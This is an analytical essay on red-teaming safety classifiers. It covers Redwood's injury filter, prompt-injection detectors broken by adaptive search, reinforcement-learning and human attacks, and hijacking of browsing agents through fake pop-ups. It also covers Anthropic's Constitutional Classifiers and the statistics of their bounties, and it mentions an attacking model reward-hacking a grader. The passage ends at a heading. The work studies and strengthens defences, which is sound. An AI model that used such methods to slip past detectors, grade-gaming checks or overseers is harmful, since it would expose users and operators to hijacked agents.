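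Labelling errors also matter at such low rates. Two people labelled each ordinary snippet, and they disagreed on 391 snippets, far more than the classifiers missed. The four classifiers missed four different snippets between them. The researchers judged only one of these clearly injurious, and the final classifier caught it. The two it missed were an ambiguous remark that someone had looked unwell and a hint that someone had died in the past.

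The false negative rate and the time an attacker needs can change separately because they depend on different failures. A test on ordinary stories counts each kind of failure as often as the generator produces it. An attacker's time depends on how easily they can find a failure by searching, however rare it is in normal use. Suppose a classifier misses vague references to illness, which appear in ordinary stories, and also misses some oddly worded deaths that the generator would almost never write. Training on the odd deaths would slow an attacker down without changing the false negative rate on ordinary stories, while training on the vague references would lower that rate but might not slow the attacker.

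Redwood estimated that about 3 in every 100,000 completions would still contain an injury with the baseline filter in place. Someone reading one completion every ten seconds would need roughly 93 hours, on average, to find a failure by chance, while a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes.

Part of this gap comes from the threat model. A real user of the system could only choose the opening, but the attackers could write the fourth sentence themselves, including sentences the generator would never have produced. Redwood allowed this partly to collect more attacks and partly because it wanted the classifier to withstand a future generator that was itself trying to evade it.

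### Redwood's correction

Redwood's first announcement presented the project as a success. In September 2022, the paper's lead researcher, Daniel Ziegler, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) that the announcement had been too positive and that he regretted the misleading impression it gave. He reported that random sampling still turned up failures and that adversarial training had not reduced their rate. The classifier also still passed egregious descriptions of injury. Nate Thomas, a co-author of the paper, used the tool to write a snippet in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. It took him about 40 minutes, and the classifier scored the snippet 0.001.

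Most of the failures the contractors found were far milder. In a typical one, a character's remark implies that the person she is talking to cut someone's throat the day before. dmz blamed the instructions, which led contractors to borderline cases by telling them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury. Labellers disagreed on about 10% of the adversarial snippets, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. The test labels also mistakenly lacked an "unsure" option, so many borderline rewrites were labelled injurious. The average of 26 minutes therefore mostly reflects the time taken to find an arguable failure. Redwood has no comparable average for egregious ones.

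The classifier may also have learned less than its improved times suggest. dmz suspected that much of the gain came from recognising signs of the tool-assisted rewrites, and one follow-up result fits this. When Redwood raised the threshold to 0.5, the classifier let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in its validation set, although people had labelled most such rewrites as injurious. Training had apparently raised their scores above 0.002 without teaching the classifier to rate them as probably injurious.

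Redwood had also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could keep using the same tactics. dmz thought that frequent retraining would have blocked those tactics and forced contractors to look for others. The classifier was also small and had only about 6,000 adversarial examples from people in its training data. Because of these choices, he did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails. That seems right, but the project also provides no evidence that better execution would have worked.

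Commenters disagreed about what the exploding-eyes example showed. Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 recognised the injury when he prompted it to work through the text step by step, but not when he asked directly. Thomas replied that text built to fool one model often won't fool another, and that the useful test would be to attack the new model with the same tools. In the terms used earlier, Pope had run a static test. Pope agreed that such an attack would be interesting but said that step-by-step reasoning gives the tools no single score to follow. As the image defences showed, removing the gradient can stop an attack without making the classifier robust. Another commenter, Sam Marks, suggested restoring a score by training a classifier on the text together with the model's reasoning.

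Nathan Helm-Burger thought the correction might be too harsh and that not finishing a task is different from failing at it. But Redwood had aimed to build a filter with no failures it could find, and its own staff found a glaring one in less than an hour.

### What a doubled search time is worth

Time to first failure is an attractive measure because it does not require estimating how rare failures are, and an operator can compare it with an attacker's budget. Later bounty programmes for language-model safeguards have also counted the hours until someone succeeds.

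If an attacker finds failures at a constant rate, with an average of T minutes between them, his chance of finding at least one in t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/T). With the tool, his chance of success within an hour would be about 99% against the baseline and 90% against the final classifier. In an eight-hour day he would find about 37 failures in the baseline and 18 in the final classifier. Halving the number of failures hardly helps an operator who must prevent every one, though it could hurt a spammer who has to pay for each message that gets through.

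Attackers can also work together. If ten people with the tool search independently at the same rate, the first of them succeeds after 2.6 minutes on average, even against the final classifier. If they share what they find and it works again, the other nine don't need to search. Doubling the time to the first discovery then adds search time only once, however often the attackers reuse the discovery before the operator fixes the weakness.

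Learning also complicates the measure, because Redwood divided the total time spent on a classifier by the number of successful rewrites rather than strictly measuring time to first failure. Suppose a contractor spends three hours finding a tactic and then uses it to produce 30 more failures in the next five hours. The average is about 15 minutes per failure, although the first took 180 minutes and each later one took 10. A newcomer would need much longer than the average to break the classifier, while someone who already knew the tactic would need less time. Redwood's contractors spent at least three days on each classifier, which gave them time to learn. A tester can separate these cases by recording when each attacker first succeeds, when later successes come and whether they use the same tactic. The record should also include attackers who never succeed, since omitting them makes the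 classifier look weaker than it is.

The results also depended on the attackers' skill. Redwood's researchers used different tactics from the contractors and found more egregious failures, so an expert might need less effort to beat the filter than the average hired attacker did.

Automation could make contractor time a poor guide to an attacker's costs. Redwood tried to train a language model to write attacks, but it had no automatic way to tell whether a snippet really described an injury, so it rewarded the model for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. Many of these were harmless snippets that one classifier had wrongly flagged, and the model kept producing similar ones. Ziegler and colleagues therefore relied on people. In Filan's interview, Ziegler argued that if a model could judge injuries reliably, Redwood should have used it as the classifier. That holds only if the model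 is cheap enough to run on every input. Otherwise, an attacker could still use it to check a few thousand candidates, and the cost of the attack would depend on the price of computing rather than on a person's time.

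## Prompt-injection detectors: from near-zero reported failures to over 90%

A successful prompt injection is often easier to verify than an injury in one of Redwood's stories. The target is usually an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks using tools such as email or a calendar. If an attacker wants the agent to send an email, a program can check whether the email was sent, so the attacker can make hundreds of attempts without anyone reading them.

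Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Four of the defences were stand-alone detectors, which are classifiers in the sense used here. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Team members Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr had also helped break the image defences. The team presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

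### Where a detector sits and what it reads

Suppose a user asks an agent who is coming to tomorrow's meeting. The agent calls its calendar tool, which returns the text of an invitation that an outsider may have written. A detector scores the text before it reaches the agent's language model. If the score is above the threshold, the system withholds the text or stops the task.

Three of the four detectors, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small classifiers. Their developers further trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google service. Detectors are popular partly because a company can add one without changing its main model.

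A detector often has to judge a text without its context, but a note asking the reader to forward an invoice may be routine in one inbox and an attack in another. Many of the texts that got past the detectors contained nothing obviously harmful, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector could not flag them without also flagging many more harmless ones.

Testing a detector on the wrong input can also give misleading results. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that an injected instruction normally arrives inside a longer document, so a test that scores the instruction alone doesn't measure how the detector performs in use. It also highlights attacks that receive very low scores, because the rest of the system may treat a low score as strong evidence that the text is safe.

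To succeed, an attack has to get past the detector and make the agent act on it. *BASIS* (2026), a study of another detector, therefore measures whether an injection is present separately from whether the agent is compromised. If a detector missed half of all injections and the agent followed a fifth of those it read, 10% would succeed, assuming the two failures were independent. But attackers look for text that does both, so the true figure can be much higher.

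### Four attack families as one loop

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by how the system responds, selects the most promising and updates the method before proposing more. The four families of attack they used carry out these steps differently.

Gradient attacks on text work like those on image classifiers, but text has no equivalent of a small change in colour. The attack computes a gradient on the numbers that represent each word inside the model, then has to find a real word with similar numbers. This makes it slow and unreliable. One well-known method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to tune a string of 20 tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads). Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack on only one defence and recommend the other three families of attack instead.

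In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker was a language model. In each five-round session, it wrote a candidate, received the system's response and a score, and tried again. After 32 sessions on each case, a training algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring candidates more likely. Nasr and colleagues also gave this attacker the section of each defence's paper that explained how the defence worked.

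The search attack leaves the attacking model unchanged and keeps a pool of past candidates. A language model writes variations on some of them, the attack tries these on the agent, and a second language model scores each result from 1 to 10. A plain yes or no instead of a score would not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so the search would be close to random. The attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

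To collect human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote a text, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text. They earned more for shorter texts, which gave them a reason to keep working after their first success.

By the paper's standard, a defence is not robust if it fails against any one of the four attacks. AutoAttack applies the same worst-case reasoning to images, but here the researchers chose which attacks to run on each defence and did not run all four on every one.

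### Results for the four detectors

Nasr and colleagues tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's working environment. They used 80 scenarios, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. AgentDojo also supplies a fixed attack, which uses the same template against every defence. The attack success rates below are shares of scenarios in which the attacker achieved their goal.

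| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | User tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

The paper summarises the Gemini results as success rates of over 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Successful searches were usually quick, with a median of 13 queries with no detector and between 21 and 46 with one.

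In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the fixed attack never succeeded even with no detector, so the zeros below the first row are not evidence of how well the detectors work. A developer who ran only this test could report a perfect record for a detector that did nothing. PromptGuard came close to doing nothing against the search, which succeeded in 75% of scenarios with or without it. PIGuard and Model Armor lowered that figure. Protect AI's 81% is not directly comparable with the undefended 75%, because the researchers left out some attacker goals when they tested that detector.

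With Gemini, PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly stopped even the fixed attack. Their weakness therefore did not appear only under an adaptive attacker.

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much. Nasr and colleagues say that all four detectors substantially reduce the agent's usefulness, although PromptGuard's effect was small. They doubt that the partial resistance would remain if the detectors were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. Because the detectors were not compared at the same false positive rate, we can't tell from the table whether PIGuard is better at recognising attacks or just flags more of everything.

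People also beat the detectors, with hundreds of successful attacks across the four. However, the competition's success rates per submission are hard to interpret because they depend on who took part and how long they kept going. For example, a participant who found a working text had a reason to submit shorter versions of it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no detector and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard in place, though PromptGuard probably did not help the attackers.

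Nasr and colleagues report that adding more detectors did not solve the problem either. They accept that detectors are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. In their test with Gemini, this was true of PIGuard and partly true of Protect AI.

### The other eight defences

Three defences relied on prompts, including Spotlighting, which marks the text the agent should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Three other defences trained the model on examples of attacks. Meta SecAlign was one of these, and its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The search succeeded 96% of the time.

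The last two used information hidden from the attacker to try to catch injections. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about this check and in 95% with full details of how it worked. Keeping the check secret therefore helped somewhat, but not enough to protect the agent in most scenarios.

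Data Sentinel, the other secret-based defence, shows why testers should not stop early. The reinforcement-learning attacker failed badly at first, had a few partial successes midway through training, and then improved quickly until it beat the defence. A tester who stopped during the early failures would have reported that Data Sentinel worked.

These twelve defences do not include systems in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any outside text. Nasr and colleagues excluded such systems because the attack is bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems suit only a limited range of tasks, since an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do.

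### What fixed and automated tests can establish

The paper's first lesson is that small, fixed tests are misleading, partly because developers often design a defence using known attacks and may fit it too closely to them. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

The researchers' second lesson is that automated attacks can break defences but are less reliable than gradient attacks on images, so a failed automated attack is weak evidence that a defence works. They also warn developers not to design defences around these particular attacks.

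Testing practice has changed only partly since 2025. *PIDS-Bench* (September 2026) still tests Protect AI and PromptGuard 2 on a fixed set of attacks and excludes adaptive attackers. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) cites Nasr and colleagues and adds a stage in which a program revises each failed injection.

### People against the search attack

The third lesson is that testers still need human attackers. Nasr and colleagues compared the competition's participants with the search on 29 combinations of defence, model and task that both had covered. The participants together succeeded on all 29, the search on 69%, and the fixed attack on none.

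One objection is that the comparison favors the humans, because a scenario counted as a human success if any of up to several hundred participants succeeded, while the search ran only once. If the search had the same 69% chance of success per run on every scenario, at least one of three independent runs would succeed on about 97% of scenarios, but more runs wouldn't help if the failures came from scenarios the search could never solve. Nasr and colleagues accept the objection and think repeated runs would help considerably, because results varied a lot from run to run.

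Comparing the search with individuals is fairer, but only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. These results support using both people and programs, but they do not establish that a skilled person beats a program.

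The human results also cover fewer situations than the figure of 29 suggests. The competition tested each defence with one user task and one attacker goal, and varied the model behind the agent. The 100% figure shows that people got past the defence in each of these combinations, but not that they would for any task.

Newer models may have changed the ranking. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) suggests that human red-teaming may be close to the limit of its usefulness as a test. Attacks that people wrote in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But this figure comes from a static test that replayed old attacks, and people who could study the newer models might do better.

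Kurakin and colleagues then attacked several models with a group of AI agents that shared notes. It worked reliably, even on models that had looked robust in public tests, and every target became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable. They had switched off Gemini's external protections, so the result applies to the models themselves and not to detectors. They also gave the attacker harmless goals unrelated to the user's task, to separate a model's ability to ignore injected instructions from its tendency to refuse harmful actions. Success rates for harmful goals could therefore be lower.

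### Automated graders that an attack can fool

Fourth, automated graders can be unreliable. A tester who runs thousands of attacks usually needs a program to decide which ones succeeded. That program is often a classifier, and an attack can fool it as well as the defence.

Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, a defence that trains the model to keep instructions separate from data. The attacker tried to make the model produce a certain phrase, and the score measured how likely the model was to produce it. The attacker learned that repeating a string many times raised the score, because language models tend to continue a repetition. The high score therefore did not show whether StruQ worked. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure.

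Reward hacking is worse than random grading errors because an attack that optimises against the grader will produce more of the kinds of answers the grader wrongly passes. Most of the attack's apparent successes can then be false.

Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. They found grading errors even in AgentDojo, where the grader only has to check what the agent did, and they had human judges decide appeals from competitors. They recommend choosing a score close to the real goal and reading what the attacker produces.

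### Did the attackers have too much help?

The search attack had access to each detector's confidence score as well as its decision. A real attacker who plants text in a web page may see neither. Other researchers treat this access as unusual. *BASIS* gives its attacker the detector's scores only in what it calls a stronger setting, and in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) the attacker adjusts the text based on the agent's behaviour, without seeing any scores.

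The human results are the best answer to this objection. Participants got past the detectors by working from the agent's visible behaviour, without knowing whether a defence was in place. An attacker can also run a published detector such as PromptGuard on his own computer and read its scores. That does not work for Model Armor, so its 90% figure depends on generous access more than the other figures do.

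*CoER* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much feedback helps an attacker. When the researchers removed all feedback, a trained attacker's success rate fell from about 39% to 30%. The feedback was a record of the agent's behaviour and earlier tries, not a detector's score, and the attacker had at most three injections per case. Feedback would probably help more over hundreds of tries.

Critics can also object that Nasr and colleagues placed no real limit on computing power. The researchers reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much it costs to break, and that a defence which falls to a cluster of processors running for 24 hours is not secure in the way cryptography is. That is a fair standard for a claim of robustness, but an operator may still care about cost, because a detector that makes each attack cost $50 would deter someone who expects to steal $10.

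The objection about the budget is weaker for the search attack, at least, which usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Most of its successes came much sooner. An operator might still stop many attackers by blocking an account or a website after a few flagged attempts, before they could make even 20 or 40 tries on the live system. The experiment did not include such a rule.

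*RATION* (2026) cautions that adaptive tests of prompt-injection defences have mostly used relatively simple benchmarks such as AgentDojo. Success rates on longer and more complicated tasks could be higher or lower.

### US government tests of agent hijacking

The US government had reported a similar gap between old and new attacks in January 2025, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no separate detector.

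The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks from the same workplace, so the increase cannot come from fitting the attack to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

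In a separate test, CAISI repeated attacks aimed at five goals 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25. If every try had the same independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so some goals probably remained hard however often the attacker tried. CAISI also recommends reporting results for each goal separately, because tricking an agent into sending a harmless email matters far less than tricking it into running a malicious program.

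A later post, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, describes a contest in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was hijacked at least once, but some were hijacked far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, while attacks developed on weaker models did not transfer as well. A tester who can develop attacks on only one model should therefore choose a resistant one.

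### Fixed, adaptive and transferred attacks on web agents

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on agents that browse the web. In each attack, a pop-up on an ordinary website asks the agent to do something that looks routine, such as signing in, and its button leads to a page or file that the attacker controls. The attack succeeds if the agent types into the fake sign-in page, grants a permission or requests the file before any alarm is raised.

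The researchers tested two agents, one that sees only screenshots and one that also receives a list of the page's buttons and links. The fixed attack used the same pop-ups against every defence. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked, though not its internal parameters, and could revise a page using feedback from up to ten tries.

| Defence | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive | Agent with page elements, fixed | Agent with page elements, adaptive |
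|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard (detector that reads screenshots) | 24% | 78% | 16% | 81% |
| WARD-2B (detector that reads screenshots and page code) | 92% | 96% | 87% | 92% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the user's task) | 61% | 88% | 70% | 74% |
| In-Context Defense (shows the agent examples of caution) | 37% | 70% | 91% | 95% |
| Average of all defences tested | 78% | 92% | 81% | 92% |

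Most of these defences had already failed against the fixed pages, so the adaptive average of 92% is less dramatic than it sounds. With no defence, the fixed pages succeeded 92% of the time on the screenshot agent and 89% on the other. Adaptation made a large difference mainly where a defence had worked against the fixed pages, as SnapGuard had. But nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, so it had mostly not recognised the injected instruction.

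Several of the same defences had cut attack success to nearly zero on an older set of pop-ups that stated their malicious purpose openly. A defence that stops nearly all attacks in one fixed test can therefore fail in another that contains a different kind of attack, even if no attacker has adapted to it. Testers need varied attacks as well as an attacker who adapts.

Zhang and colleagues also took pages they had optimised against one agent and tried them, unchanged, on two agents built on other models but protected by the same defences. The pages succeeded 97–98% of the time on the original agents and 84–95% on the new ones. An attacker can thus optimise pages on their own agent and use them against someone else's without querying it first. The agents and the attacker all ran on fairly small models, so the exact rates may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

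Finally, the researchers retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. It then stopped all the fixed attacks, but its false positive rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for the screenshot agent and to 77% for the other agent. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. Testers need harmless examples that closely resemble the attacks to catch this kind of failure, because ordinary web pages with few pop-ups could have missed it.

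## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: three generations tested and deployed

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, pays outsiders to attack its own classifiers and has published results for several versions. Its Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The second used one classifier to check both together, at first alone and later as part of a two-stage system. The third starts with a check that uses very little compute and examines the guarded model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes and generates text.

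The latest version takes far less compute to run than the first. Anthropic says it is also more robust, but the published evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for the reduction in compute.

### Training from a list of rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the content the classifier should allow or forbid. Their constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household products. The allowed categories matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples may learn to flag a whole subject, much as the retrained web-page detector WARD-2B learned to flag pop-ups in general.

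Language models then turn the list into training data:

1. A model with no training to refuse requests writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Programs translate and reword these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model writes further attacks, working from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The researchers add a large pool of harmless material.

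Anthropic trains a smaller or older Claude model on the resulting examples. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting all generally helped the classifiers catch more attacks at a fixed false positive rate. The method still depends on the attacks that people and models think of in advance, so people need to test it by looking for others.

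### Separate classifiers for input and output

In the first generation, the input classifier read the user's message. The output classifier's task was harder because users see Claude's answer as it is generated. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. The system stopped the answer if the estimate rose above a threshold, so one high estimate was enough to cut off a harmless answer.

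Sharma and colleagues measured how much each part of the defence contributed, using a random tenth of the queries from their first bounty programme, which paid people for successful attacks. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the queries, partly because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them through. Claude's training to refuse reduced this to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

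### Two tests by people in 2025

The first bounty offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one strategy that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants worked on it for a total of an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and none succeeded. But these classifiers also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made them unusable in practice.

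Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In tests, it reduced the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. This version covered only chemical weapons. The same method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% when applied to the first bounty's wider constitution. The paper's two best-known results, resistance to thousands of hours of human attack and a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals, therefore come from different systems.

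In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a classifier-guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal.

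Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone planning to use the answers would have to try them out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared. Both points are fair, but a real attacker could continue for more than seven days.

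### Reading the whole exchange

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attribute the first generation's main weakness to reading input and output separately. An answer can look harmless on its own but be harmful as a reply to a particular question. They replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the user's message and then keeps scoring the answer in that context. This needed no special training, because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

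Some attacks on the first generation also made Claude less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on a set of difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They worry about this difference because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that reduce accuracy even less.

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the original pair, because a larger model now had to read the output.

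### A cascade of two classifiers

A cascade reduces compute by running a lightweight classifier on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one only on the exchanges that the first flags. Suppose the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and 10% of harmless ones, and the second stage then flags 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 0.3% of the harmless ones. Together they catch about 93% of harmful exchanges and flag 0.03% of harmless ones. A 10% false positive rate is acceptable in the first stage because its flags trigger a second check rather than a refusal.

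The drawback is that the second stage checks only what the first stage sends it, so an attack that the first stage misses gets past the whole system, however good the second stage is. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to send on the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections.

In Anthropic's two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, which ran on roughly 10% of traffic. The first stage therefore accounted for about 77% of the total compute (0.33 out of 0.33 + 0.10). The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Only part of that saving came from the cascade, because the newer second-stage classifier alone used three times less compute than the exchange classifier.

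### A probe inside the guarded model

The first stage used most of the remaining compute, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. A probe reads the activations that Claude already computed while processing the conversation. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score z. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a probability of harm.

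Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma models to illustrate how much computation a probe saves. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Each of the probe's training examples had one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position in proportion to e^z, where z is its score, so that high scores counted most. If one position scores −3 and another 3, the first gets about 0.25% of their combined weight, so the probe can score a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty.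 The averaging stops a single odd token from triggering a flag. Each change helped on its own, and using both worked best.

In the final system, the probe reads everything and passes on exchanges that score above its threshold. For those, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. An attacker who fools the classifier may still fail because the probe's score remains high.

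Combining scores helps most when the two parts make different mistakes. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and classifier together also let fewer attacks through than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the same data they used to measure success, so the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new data. The bias is probably small for the probe and classifier, because equal weights did almost as well.

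All these attempts were static attacks. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, says the model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible, since an attacker controls the text and not the activations, but replaying old attacks cannot establish it. The bounty was adaptive, but it tested the complete system, not the probe alone.

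### How the bounty counts a failure

Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and asked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them.

A language model wrote the grading rubric, a checklist of key information, from the answers a model without safeguards gave to each question. A candidate answer passed if it met at least half as many items as the unguarded model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on more than five of the eight questions.

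The focus on many questions comes from Anthropic's view of the threat. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert would need reliable and detailed help with most steps of a long process, and could not easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the first bounty's goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak for some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The later definition partly meets this objection by counting an attack that answers six questions, though it still excludes one that gives complete answers to five.

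Attackers can also exploit the grading rubric. In the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly did this instead of defeating the classifiers. Some answers passed because they were long enough to include many of the expected terms. The grader in the public demonstration erred in the opposite direction, refusing to grade about 1% of submissions.

### The results for four systems

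Cunningham and colleagues divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries that participants sent. A raw count would have favoured the system that received the fewest queries. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from the counts, as explained below.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk finds | Queries | Finds per 1,000 queries (95% interval) | Live traffic refused |
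|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large, and anyone who runs the systems can easily verify it. According to Anthropic, the final version would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

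The discovery rate also falls at each step, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the last system is the most robust, but that system's rate is based on a single discovery.

### Is the latest system really more robust?

If finds occur independently and at a constant rate per query, the number of finds in a round follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k finds is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!, where μ is the expected number. A 95% interval for μ contains every value that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low or lower.

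For one find, the lower end is the μ that gives a 2.5% chance of one or more finds, about 0.025. The upper end is the μ that gives a 2.5% chance of one or none, about 5.57. Dividing both by 198 gives 0.0001 to 0.028 finds per thousand queries. The same calculation for the 13 finds gives 6.9 to 22.2, or 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand. The latest system's true rate could therefore be far below the first generation's, or about the same.

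Two intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference, so it is better to compare the counts directly. The two rounds produced 14 finds in 893,000 queries, and 22% of those queries went to the latest system. If both systems were equally robust, each find would have had a 22% chance of falling in the latest system's round. The chance that at most one of the 14 did so is

0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15

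Even with no improvement, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about 15% of the time, and researchers usually require 5% or less. The new system may well be more robust, but the bounty was too small to establish it. With no finds instead of one, the figure would have been about 4% (0.778^13, since only 13 finds would remain), so a single find determines whether the result meets the 5% threshold.

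The evidence that reading the whole exchange helps is somewhat stronger. The three systems that do this had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first generation. The same calculation gives about 4.5%. This is suggestive, but I would not rely on it heavily, because the decision to pool the three systems came after their results were known.

 The calculation also assumes that finds are independent. If one participant reported several attacks built on the same weakness, the real uncertainty is larger.

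### What else changed between rounds

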